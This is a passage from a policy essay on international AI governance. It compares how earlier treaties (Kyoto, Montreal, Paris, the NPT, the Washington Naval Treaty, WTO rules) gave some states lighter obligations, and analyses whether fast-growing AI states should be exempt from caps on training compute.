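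This covers training more directly than the 2023 commitments did and, unlike them, provides for a reviewer. But the reviewer works for the company under review, and none of the four layers sends the results to the government or the public. There is no record of compliance yet because the deadlines for hiring auditors and putting minimum controls in place have not passed, and outsiders may never see one if the auditors' reports stay with the boards.

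According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), signatories of the November 2026 Paris Call promised to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The evaluations will focus particularly on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. Developers agreed to disclose known risks, give qualified independent experts access for testing and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

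No one is assigned to review whether the signatories do these things. They will only study whether to create a special mechanism for cooperation. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up.

The meeting also showed how easily an appeal can seem to have more support than it does. President Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", in a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). About 50 people took part, including the US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan, but only six governments and ten companies signed. BetaKit lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that did not. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could choose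 different ways of monitoring models, according to Libnanews. Pledge-and-review is meant to allow such differences, but without common reports it will be difficult to tell whether a state's approach is weaker than the others.

Britain intends to make AI a prominent part of its 2027 G20 presidency. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain would at least be putting the question to the two governments whose absence matters most.

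### From companies to states

How companies have kept their pledges is only indirect evidence of how states would behave. A company can lose customers and staff over a broken promise, or face a lawsuit. A government worries about elections, alliances and military strength, and it can classify information that a company would have to disclose. Companies may also make pledges to discourage lawmakers from passing stricter rules, but no legislature has similar authority over states.

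States have some advantages over companies too. Two governments can agree that each will hold back only while the other does. Competing companies that agreed to limit their output this way might break antitrust law, and Anthropic made its old promise alone. A government can also send inspectors and use its intelligence services to find out whether a rival complies, while companies mostly depend on what their rivals publish.

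The evidence applies directly in one respect, because companies would have to carry out a state's pledge. If the United States promised that developers would protect their model weights, the value of that promise would depend largely on security at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few others. Washington could make the promise more reliable by passing a law and enforcing it. The September accord leaves that for later, with the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

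## How earlier treaties gave some states lighter obligations

States differ far more than AI companies do in wealth, size and responsibility for past damage, so treaty negotiators often give some states lighter duties, later deadlines or money. Lawyers call these differentiated obligations. They worked well in the Montreal Protocol, but in the Kyoto Protocol they helped keep the United States out.

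### Common but differentiated responsibilities

In environmental law, the principle behind lighter obligations is "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every state shares the duty to protect the environment, but some have to do more than others. Governments first adopted this wording at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Its supporters rely on three arguments, which often support heavier obligations for different countries.

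One argument for giving some states lighter obligations is that whoever caused most of the harm should do most to repair it. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani 2026) cites figures of 57 per cent for developed countries' share of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and 0.4 per cent for the least developed countries' share. Critics reply that most of the people responsible are dead and didn't know they were doing harm. That excuse doesn't cover the roughly 42 per cent of all emissions up to 2019 that came after 1990, but developing countries produced a growing share of those.

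The argument from ability to pay is less contentious than the argument from past emissions, because nobody has to accept blame. Income per person is about 100 times higher in Iceland than in South Sudan, so giving up the same amount of money hurts an Icelander far less. A country's ability to pay also changes as it gets richer, while its record of past emissions is permanent. Basing obligations on ability to pay would place heavy duties on Qatar and Singapore, which contributed little to past emissions.

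Poor countries also claim a right to develop. The 1992 *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* states that its parties "have a right to, and should, promote sustainable development". Its preamble says that developing countries' share of world emissions will grow. An equal limit at today's levels would let rich countries keep what they gained from cheap coal and deny others the same chance. However, people need electricity and income, not coal itself, so the argument gets weaker as clean energy gets cheaper.

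Rich countries long resisted the first argument. The Rio declaration, which is not binding, bases their leading role partly on their contribution to the damage. Diplomats were more careful with the climate convention, whose statement of the principle mentions only "respective capabilities". In all the decisions under the UN climate treaties, Rajamani found just one reference to "historical responsibility". It is in the Cancún text of 2010, which the Mexican hosts drafted themselves and presented in the final hours as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

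In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice named both past emissions and present capabilities as grounds for treating states differently. Rajamani, who advised Vanuatu in the case, thinks this settles the old dispute over those grounds. But when the court explained how much care customary law requires of each state, it relied mostly on capability. Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) describes this as a loss for poor countries, because unless past emissions count, they can ask for money only as charity and not as something they are owed.

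### Kyoto's fixed lists

The Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets applied only to countries on a list, roughly the rich OECD members and the former Soviet bloc. States had largely put themselves on the list, and no income or emissions threshold determined who belonged on it. In Berlin in 1995, governments had agreed to exempt developing countries from new commitments, on the view that rich countries should go first. This seemed fair at the time, since the average American emitted about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person.

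American senators disagreed. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution after its main sponsors, advised against signing any climate agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. According to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997), the resolution passed 95–0, less than five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol.

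A commitment to slow the rise in China's emissions by a set amount by a set date might have satisfied the first condition, which did not require equal cuts. Before the Kyoto conference, the United States had also proposed "graduation requirements for developing countries", or rules for moving a party from lighter to full obligations, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 105-54*. The final protocol contained neither such a commitment nor graduation requirements.

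The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but said it would not send the treaty to the Senate until developing countries also made commitments, as the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* reported in 1998. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001 and complained that it exempted China and India.

China's emissions then grew much faster than most people had expected. It emitted about 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1997, overtook the United States in 2006 and reached nearly 10 billion tonnes in 2012, when Kyoto's first period ended. By then it emitted more than the United States and the European Union together, and still had no target. The senators had predicted that developing countries' emissions would overtake the OECD's "as early as 2015", but they did so before 2010.

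Kyoto's conflict with the Byrd-Hagel resolution only partly explains why the United States never ratified the protocol, although the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, written by opponents of such treaties, gives it as the reason. The resolution was not binding, and many senators might have used its second condition to reject any treaty with deep cuts, whatever China promised. But the exemption gave them an objection shared by even strong supporters of climate action, such as John Kerry, who voted for the resolution and later signed the Paris Agreement for the United States. Rajamani also blames the rigid division between countries for Kyoto's demise.

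### Montreal's grace period and fund

The Montreal Protocol requires every state to stop using the same ozone-depleting chemicals, but gives developing countries more time. Originally, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year could delay its obligations for a fixed grace period of ten years. For CFCs, the gap grew to 14 years because the parties brought forward the rich countries' deadline. The deadline for developing countries was 2010.

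Developing countries also had to meet intermediate targets, freezing their CFC use in 1999, halving it by 2005 and cutting it by 85 per cent by 2007. These targets were normally set relative to each country's average use from 1995 to 1997, so a country that used more in those years could also use more later. Grace periods generally carry this risk, though a limit of 0.3 kilograms per person reduced it here.

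Rich countries had used most of the CFCs, and poor ones wanted affordable refrigerators. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, partly because they expected to have to buy substitutes from Western companies. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund that pays developing countries' incremental costs, the extra expense of switching away from CFCs. If an ordinary refrigerator factory costs $10 million and one that uses no CFCs costs $11 million (invented figures), the fund can pay the $1 million difference. Developing and industrialised countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs the fund. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

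The treaty also ties developing countries' obligations to the funding they receive. A developing country can notify the other parties that it can't comply because it hasn't received enough help. While they consider what to do, they can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it over that failure.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Its fund for developing countries has received more than $4 billion, and those countries largely met their 2010 deadline for phasing out CFCs. China closed its last official CFC factories in 2007, two and a half years early, after the fund had promised it $150 million to end production. Scientists later traced illegal CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, which was a serious breach, but emissions fell again once the breach became public.

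A fixed end date, reliable funding, affordable substitutes and the small number of companies that made the chemicals probably explain much of this success. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Nobody can say how well the grace period would have worked without these advantages.

In 2016 the parties used the method again for HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. This time they split the developing countries into two groups, with one required to freeze its HFC use in 2024 and the other in 2028. The later group includes India, Pakistan and some very rich Gulf states, which argued that air conditioning is hard to replace in extreme heat. Treaty members can therefore base a grace period on how hard a duty is to meet, as well as on poverty.

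### Self-differentiation in Paris

The Paris Agreement has no list of countries with targets. Each party decides how much to do in its own nationally determined contribution, which Rajamani calls self-differentiation. The procedures are largely common to all parties. Developed countries should set absolute targets for their whole economies, while the treaty only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. Developed countries must also provide money. But the treaty doesn't define either group, so each state can decide which group it belongs to.

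Rich countries refused to sign another treaty with Kyoto's lists, and the large developing countries didn't want to give up the advantages those lists gave them. A 2014 joint statement by the United States and China supplied the compromise by adding the words "in the light of different national circumstances" to the old principle. China and India could argue that they changed nothing, while the United States could argue that a country's duties would now grow with its economy.

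At least one large emitter has made stronger commitments over time under this system. China's first NDC promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that emissions per unit of economic output would fall. In September 2025 it announced its first absolute target, a cut in greenhouse gases of 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. China could set this target without being moved from one list of countries to another. However, it didn't specify the level of the peak, and cheaper clean technology may explain the new target better than the treaty does.

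Self-differentiation also left the question of fairness largely unanswered. Parties have to explain why their NDCs are fair, but according to Rajamani they tend to choose whichever measures of fairness suit them. The stocktake can't correct this because it assesses only collective progress.

The old division survives most clearly in climate finance. In 2024, governments set a goal of $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035. They expected developed countries to lead and only encouraged others to contribute. In the case before the International Court of Justice, Argentina argued that the 1992 lists still determine who counts as developed, while Japan and South Africa argued that the categories can change (Badanova, 2025).

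### Two classes in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets members that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their nuclear weapons. These nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections to check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

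The states that created the danger therefore have the lighter obligations, although the argument from past contribution would give them the heavier ones. The drafters had little choice if they wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to join, since neither would have disarmed. The bargain was still worthwhile for many other states because it also restrained their neighbours.

About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel, all believed to have nuclear weapons, never signed it. North Korea joined but gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, changed its mind before the notice expired, and announced its final withdrawal in 2003. Finke notes that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and that many other members do not recognise the withdrawal.

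Four more countries have become nuclear-armed in over half a century, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he spoke of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason. American security guarantees made nuclear weapons less necessary for Germany, Japan and South Korea, and the United States put heavy pressure on allies that considered building them.

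Disarmament has been more disappointing. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. None of the five nuclear powers has disarmed. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the other states could no longer make an extension depend on progress toward disarmament. Many of them have since signed a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed.

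The NPT does not let any more states become nuclear-weapon states under its terms. India has had nuclear weapons for decades, but unless the members amended the treaty, it could join only by giving them up. This rule is hard to defend as fair, but without it, a state could earn the right to keep nuclear weapons by testing one successfully, and the treaty would reward the proliferation it is meant to prevent.

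### The Washington ratios

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were about to start an expensive race to build battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and similar large warships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy could have 175,000 each. The parties also stopped most construction of such ships for ten years and limited each ship to 35,000 tons.

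Japan, the rising power, thus accepted a stricter limit than the established powers. It had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage and received 60, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. The United States justified the ratio mainly by the size of existing fleets. American negotiators also knew from decoded Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent. In compensation, the three powers agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. This favoured Japan because its fleet was already close by.

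The treaty stopped the battleship race, and the parties scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. They then competed in cruisers, since the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers and gave Japan a slightly better ratio for some types of ship. Many Japanese naval officers still thought the terms humiliating. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the next year.

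In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936. Japan wanted equal limits, and the treaty had no procedure for revising the ratio as a country grew stronger. But by then Japan had conquered Manchuria and the armed forces dominated its politics, so I doubt that another 52,500 tons would have kept it in the treaty. The unequal ratio mattered more because resentment of it helped opponents of naval limits discredit the politicians who had accepted them.

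Finke considers the treaty a relative success, although some parties violated it in spirit or outright. It lasted about 14 years, during which no party could simply leave.

### Graduation

Very few countries have changed category under the 1992 climate convention, which has two lists of developed countries. Badanova records the amendments to these lists. Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein and Monaco joined one of them, as did the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which replaced Czechoslovakia. Malta and Cyprus joined later. Turkey left the list of countries that have to provide money. No large developing country has joined either list, and neither have Singapore, Qatar or South Korea, which are now rich.

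A state that gives up developing-country status can lose access to funds and may have to start paying into them. A state can usually also veto such a change. Under Kyoto, for example, the parties could not change a country's entry in the list of targets without its written consent. Other countries in the group may also discourage a member from leaving, because they could be next.

In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that a state's status as developed or developing can change. It described a spectrum, with states in the middle that have developed considerably since 1992 and can now do more. Judge Xue Hanqin objected that no clear criteria define this middle group, which by her count contains 110 countries. Rajamani replies that the older categories had no criteria either. Badanova points out that the court didn't say who decides when a state has changed status. The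 Green Climate Fund, for instance, still pays only countries outside the 1992 list.

A numerical rule avoids some of this, but states can still dispute how it applies. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies, certain poor countries may subsidise exports until their income per person has been at least $1,000, in 1990 dollars, for three years in a row. India passed that level and kept its subsidies, arguing that it was entitled to a further eight years to phase them out. A WTO panel ruled against it in 2019. India appealed, but the appeals body stopped working soon afterwards because the United States had blocked new appointments, and the appeal remains undecided.

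The WTO has no official list of developing countries, apart from the least developed ones. Members mostly decide for themselves whether to claim developing-country status, as AP's *China gives up developing-country benefits to boost WTO* explains. About 150 provisions give developing countries "special and differential treatment", such as more time to carry out an agreement, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*. The United States had long objected that China, the world's largest exporter, could claim such treatment.

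On 23 September 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Fortune (2025) said this removed an obstacle to American agreement on WTO reform. According to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025), a Chinese diplomat said the next day that China would still keep its status as a developing country, its rights under existing agreements and its position in all other international bodies. It would also continue to defend other developing countries' right to special treatment.

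China probably gave up little in practice, since it had already accepted stricter terms than most developing countries when it joined the WTO in 2001. The promise is also unilateral, and China could withdraw it. But a promise of this kind lets a country give up the benefits of developing-country status while keeping the status itself. That makes it easier for a proud government to take on full duties, and it does not force other developing countries to do the same. Brazil, Singapore and South Korea had made similar statements in 2019.

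| Treaty | Basis for different duties | Duration | Graduation rule | Compensation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Membership of a list drawn up in 1992 | No end date | Amendment, with the state's consent | Money and technology for developing countries | The United States stayed out and China's emissions nearly tripled |
| Montreal | Development and chemical use per person | Originally ten years, 14 for CFCs | Grace period expires | Fund for the extra cost of switching | All UN members joined and CFC use almost ended |
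| Paris | Each state's own judgement | Until the state changes its NDC | None, but expects stronger pledges over time | Money from developed countries | Nearly all states joined, with weak pledges |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear explosion before 1967 | Permanent | None | Peaceful technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament | Few new nuclear powers, but no disarmament by the original five |
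| Washington | Mainly the size of existing fleets | About 14 years | None | Limits on Pacific fortifications | Battleship race stopped until Japan left |

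## Whether states with fast-growing AI capabilities should have lighter obligations

China still calls itself a developing country, yet only the United States is ahead of it in AI. Kenya is a developing country with no frontier developer. A treaty that gave all developing countries lighter duties would treat the two alike, much as the Kyoto Protocol did with China and far poorer countries. The question of lighter duties for fast-growing states therefore mixes up three groups: a close follower of the leader, states building much more computing capacity from a low base, and states with very little capacity.

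### How far behind the followers are

China follows the United States closely, and estimates of its lag range from almost nothing to nine months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated a lag of four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months.

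Stanford University's AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March (Business Today, 2026). A small difference in scores can still take months to make up, and by November the gap may have been widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimated it at up to nine months, because Washington had restricted Chinese companies from renting chips in other Asian countries and American developers had made their models harder to distil.

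China is much further behind in computing power. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips that they rent abroad. China's own chips will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that it would produce only about 11 per cent as much in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the necessary memory that year.

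A state can develop AI models nearly as capable as the leader's while using far less training compute. Epoch AI lists about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released that September. Grok 4 used 33 times as much compute but scored 147 on Epoch AI's scale of ability, compared with 145 for Qwen3-Max. Both compute figures are speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. Still, a treaty that classified states by training compute alone might treat China as a distant latecomer.

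The states building from a low base include the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Japan. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the money that governments have publicly committed to national AI projects, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from the American think tank CNAS. Most of these projects depend on foreign companies, with more than three fifths naming a foreign partner and four fifths of those having an American one. These states are acquiring data centres faster than they are acquiring developers who could train a frontier model.

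Countries other than the United States and China share the remaining 18 per cent of computing power, and most have almost none. Outside the ten biggest spenders, national AI budgets rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes gaps in education, research capacity and infrastructure, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) adds that African countries face high chip costs. Research alone doesn't seem to help much. India publishes 7.6 per cent of the world's AI papers, slightly more than the United States, but ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that this has not produced frontier capability.

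The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Training compute for notable models has grown faster, about fourfold a year, which is possible because developers can put more chips and time into a single run.

### What latecomers ask for

American companies trained most of the models that now alarm governments, so holding latecomers to the same limits can seem unfair. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called climate change and AI "chapters of the same story, the story of power", as The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reported. India made a similar complaint in climate diplomacy, and *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) gives its forceful campaigning much of the credit for the Paris Agreement's lighter duties for developing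 countries.

A dangerous model trained in 2028 is equally dangerous whoever trained the models of 2024. As supporters of lighter duties can point out, the leading states' past work made the 2028 model possible and made those states rich, but latecomers use many of the same methods without having paid to develop them. Past contribution is a better reason to have the leaders pay for testing and monitoring everywhere than to let latecomers train bigger models.

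Lighter duties could also be based on what a state can manage. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes an approach in international law that ties duties to capabilities. This approach protects a country that has no regulator and few engineers, but it is a poor argument for exempting a fast-growing state, because that state's duties would become heavier each year.

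Latecomers also fear that equal limits would freeze the leaders' advantage. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* criticizes leading countries' dominance in setting standards and calls for protecting every country's right to develop and use AI equally. China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Jia Guide, used similar language at a UN meeting in July 2026, saying that countries have a right to choose AI products independently and "should not be coerced into taking sides" (Zhang 2026, *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides*).

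Whether an equal limit freezes the gap between countries depends on what it limits. If the leaders have reached 10²⁷ FLOP per run and a follower has reached 10²⁶, capping everyone's runs at 10²⁷ stops the leaders' runs from growing but doesn't constrain the follower until it has caught up. A cap on each country's total training compute, set in proportion to present use, could instead lock in a gap similar to the sevenfold difference between the American and Chinese shares of computing power.

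Even a cap on single runs would be unfair if it were lower than the leaders' largest past runs. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI could keep using a model trained with about five times that much compute, but no latecomer could use as much to train one. For the cap to be equal, the leaders would have to share the use of such models or withdraw them.

A more practical argument is that states will not join without some concession. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, thinks binding rules on extreme risks will not attract broad support unless the same agreement includes access to AI. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had not helped to write. The prime minister of Belize, John Briceño,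 gave a similar warning about dependence.

These governments mostly ask for a vote, access and money. The *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, calls for equality among states and a just economic order. The group also supports a global fund for AI capacity, according to WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026). None of these is a request to train models that other states may not. Hindustan Times reported that the UAE, Kenya and South Africa also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier models. Signing an appeal commits them to very little, so they might demand more in treaty negotiations.

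India's government did not sign. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that India and many other developing countries judge proposals on AI by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. In The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian adviser on defence and technology argues that India should join any open framework but accept oversight only in return for fair access to computing power and models. He also supports internationally agreed capability thresholds, with intrusive verification only for the most capable systems. He is asking for equal thresholds and better access, not an exemption, though this is one columnist's view and not Indian policy.

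China is the one member a training treaty cannot do without, and Jia's remarks include no request for a looser cap on Chinese training runs. China's decision in 2025 to stop seeking new special treatment at the WTO suggests that it might accept equal duties if it could keep calling itself a developing country.

### How an exemption could defeat the treaty

The most direct objection to lighter duties is that a country with a small share of the world's chips can still have enough for one very large training run, and the danger comes from such runs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. A tenth of those, working together at half speed, would perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days.

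The best reply is that some states are further from being able to train dangerous models than their chip counts suggest. Companies need most of their chips to serve users and run experiments, and linking 200,000 of them is hard. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A Gulf state might own enough chips and still lack people who could use them for frontier training. But this doesn't justify a different limit for states that do become able to train such models.

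Exempt states could also attract developers from elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, notes that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are making it harder to build data centres in the United States, while Gulf states advertise their energy and capital. If Gulf states were exempt from training limits, they could advertise that too.

Companies already go abroad to get around restrictions on chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Chinese developers also rented chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reported that when the United States tightened its rules on such rentals, the region had spare capacity and the Chinese developer Zhipu was said to have delayed its releases.

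A treaty can close much of this gap if each state's pledge covers its companies wherever they train, as State A's specimen pledge does. An American developer training in Abu Dhabi would still be under the American cap. The rule doesn't cover a new company that foreign engineers set up in the exempt state with local money, and some governments would welcome such companies.

The remaining objection is that leading states will not hold back while a rival catches up. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow itself down with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. The US Senate objected similarly to China's exemption from the Kyoto Protocol. An exemption in an AI treaty would let such opponents say that the treaty restrained only the United States.

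However, the Trump administration objects to more than unequal duties. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express. Trump has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax". Equal duties may therefore be necessary for American membership but far from sufficient.

A leading state might also tolerate some catching up. If China moved from a tenth of the cap to half of it, the United States would still have the more capable models, and would have lost part of its lead in return for a limit on everybody. Letting a state exceed the cap would be harder to accept, and some advocates of strict limits would allow no exceptions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would treat any unauthorised development beyond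 its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence.

### Promises from a rising power

An exempt state could offer to accept the cap once it has caught up. The leading states would have reason to doubt the offer, even if the exempt state meant it.

The political scientist James Fearon described the underlying problem in a 1995 article on why states go to war when both would be better off with a settlement. A state that expects to grow weaker may attack a rising rival now. The rival would promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that the same problem explains several other kinds of conflict. The problem is worst when power shifts quickly and by a large amount, because the benefits of peace can then be too small to make up for what the declining state will lose.

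In AI, the equivalent of attacking early would usually be to keep training at full speed. Suppose a continued race is worth 6 to State A, the leader, and 2 to State B, the follower (all values are invented). If both stop at the cap for good, State A gets 8 and State B gets 4, because both are safer. But once State B has caught up, it could exceed the cap while State A still complies. State B would then get 7 and State A would get 3.

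State B would promise today to stop at the cap, because it would get 4 under the deal and 2 without it. But once it reaches the cap, it will get 4 if it stops and 7 if it continues. State A expects State B to continue, which would leave State A with 3 if it had kept to the deal, so State A keeps racing and gets 6. Each state ends up 2 worse off than under the deal, which both wanted.

The promise becomes more credible if State B would gain less by breaking it. If State A could detect a run above the cap early and quickly resume its own training, breaking out might be worth only 3 to State B, and State B would then prefer to stop. State B would therefore have to accept meters and inspectors before it caught up. It could still remove them later, but doing so would warn State A.

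Finke asks how much warning states need in a similar case, where a lagging country outside the treaty buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building. Since construction can take as little as four months, he recommends that any state wanting to withdraw give four months' notice. That is fairly short, as 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites required four months' notice or less.

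Whether the United States or China is the rising power may depend on whether a treaty caps training runs. China's share of computing power has been falling, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could drop to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Without a treaty, China has reason to wonder whether the United States would keep a promise of restraint after its lead had grown. A cap would reverse this, because the leader would stop while the follower kept growing until it reached the cap. This makes the leader reluctant to sign, since the treaty itself would shift power towards the follower.

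If governments believed that a race might well end in catastrophe, they would gain so much from an agreement that even a large shift in power might not prevent one. The commitment problem is therefore most serious for governments that doubt the danger.

### A follower at a tenth of the cap

Suppose the leading states cap their training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP each. State B, whose largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP, has a ten-year exemption, like the original grace period in the Montreal Protocol. If its largest run grows by a factor of g each year, it will reach the leading states' cap in log 10 / log g years.

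| Yearly growth of State B's largest run | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Exemption left at that point | Largest run after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 17 months | 8.6 years | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 8.3 years | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 2.5-fold | 30 months | 7.5 years | 9.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 2-fold | 40 months | 6.7 years | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

State B probably couldn't keep up fivefold growth for five years, since it would run out of chips, power or money. But it needs only 17 months at that rate to catch up. Even if its runs only double each year, the exemption lasts more than twice as long as the gap.

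The calculation also assumes that the leaders' cap stays fixed. If training efficiency triples each year and the leaders lower their cap to match, State B will reach the falling cap after about 10 months at fivefold growth and 15 months at twofold growth. It could reach it sooner by moving chips it already has from other work to one large run.

A ten-year exemption made more sense for CFCs than it would for AI, because a country that used small amounts of CFCs for ten years did little damage. A state with the same exemption under an AI treaty could become the most dangerous in the world well before the exemption ended.

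### Designs compared

The table shows how five designs would apply to State B if its largest training run grows two- to fivefold a year and the leaders' cap stays fixed at 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Design | What State B does | Concern it meets | Concern it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Passes the cap after 17–40 months if it wants to | Latecomers can join without any burden | The largest run, relocation of developers and leaders' fear of losing their lead |
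| One-year grace period | Grows to 2–5 × 10²⁶ before the cap applies | Time to set up a regulator | A rush before the deadline and pressure to extend it |
| Same duties for any run above a common threshold | Announces and tests large runs from the start, and stops at the cap | The danger from a large run anywhere | Leaders keep their commercial advantage |
| Automatic graduation at 3 × 10²⁶ | Takes on full duties after 8–19 months | States that are really behind have lighter duties | Disputes over measurement and a reason to under-report |
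| Equal limits with shared access | Stops at the cap but gets help and some use of leaders' systems | Latecomers share the benefits | Dependence on the leaders and misuse of shared models |

Kenya does not need a permanent exemption, because it is nowhere near the cap. The exemption would matter only to states that might pass the cap, and these are the states it is most important for the treaty to cover. A permanent exemption could also make it harder for the leading states to withdraw. Treaty law lets a state withdraw after certain fundamental changes that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks the sudden rise of a lagging non-signatory could be such a change. If the treaty exempted a fast-growing state, the leading states could hardly claim that they had not foreseen its growth, so they would need an explicit right to lift their own caps.

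A one-year grace period ends before State B reaches a fixed cap. But if the leaders' cap falls each year, State B would, at the fastest growth rate, reach it about two months before the grace period ends. State B would also have a strong incentive to start its biggest run just before the deadline. The treaty could prevent this by applying the cap from the start and exempting State B only from paperwork during the first year.

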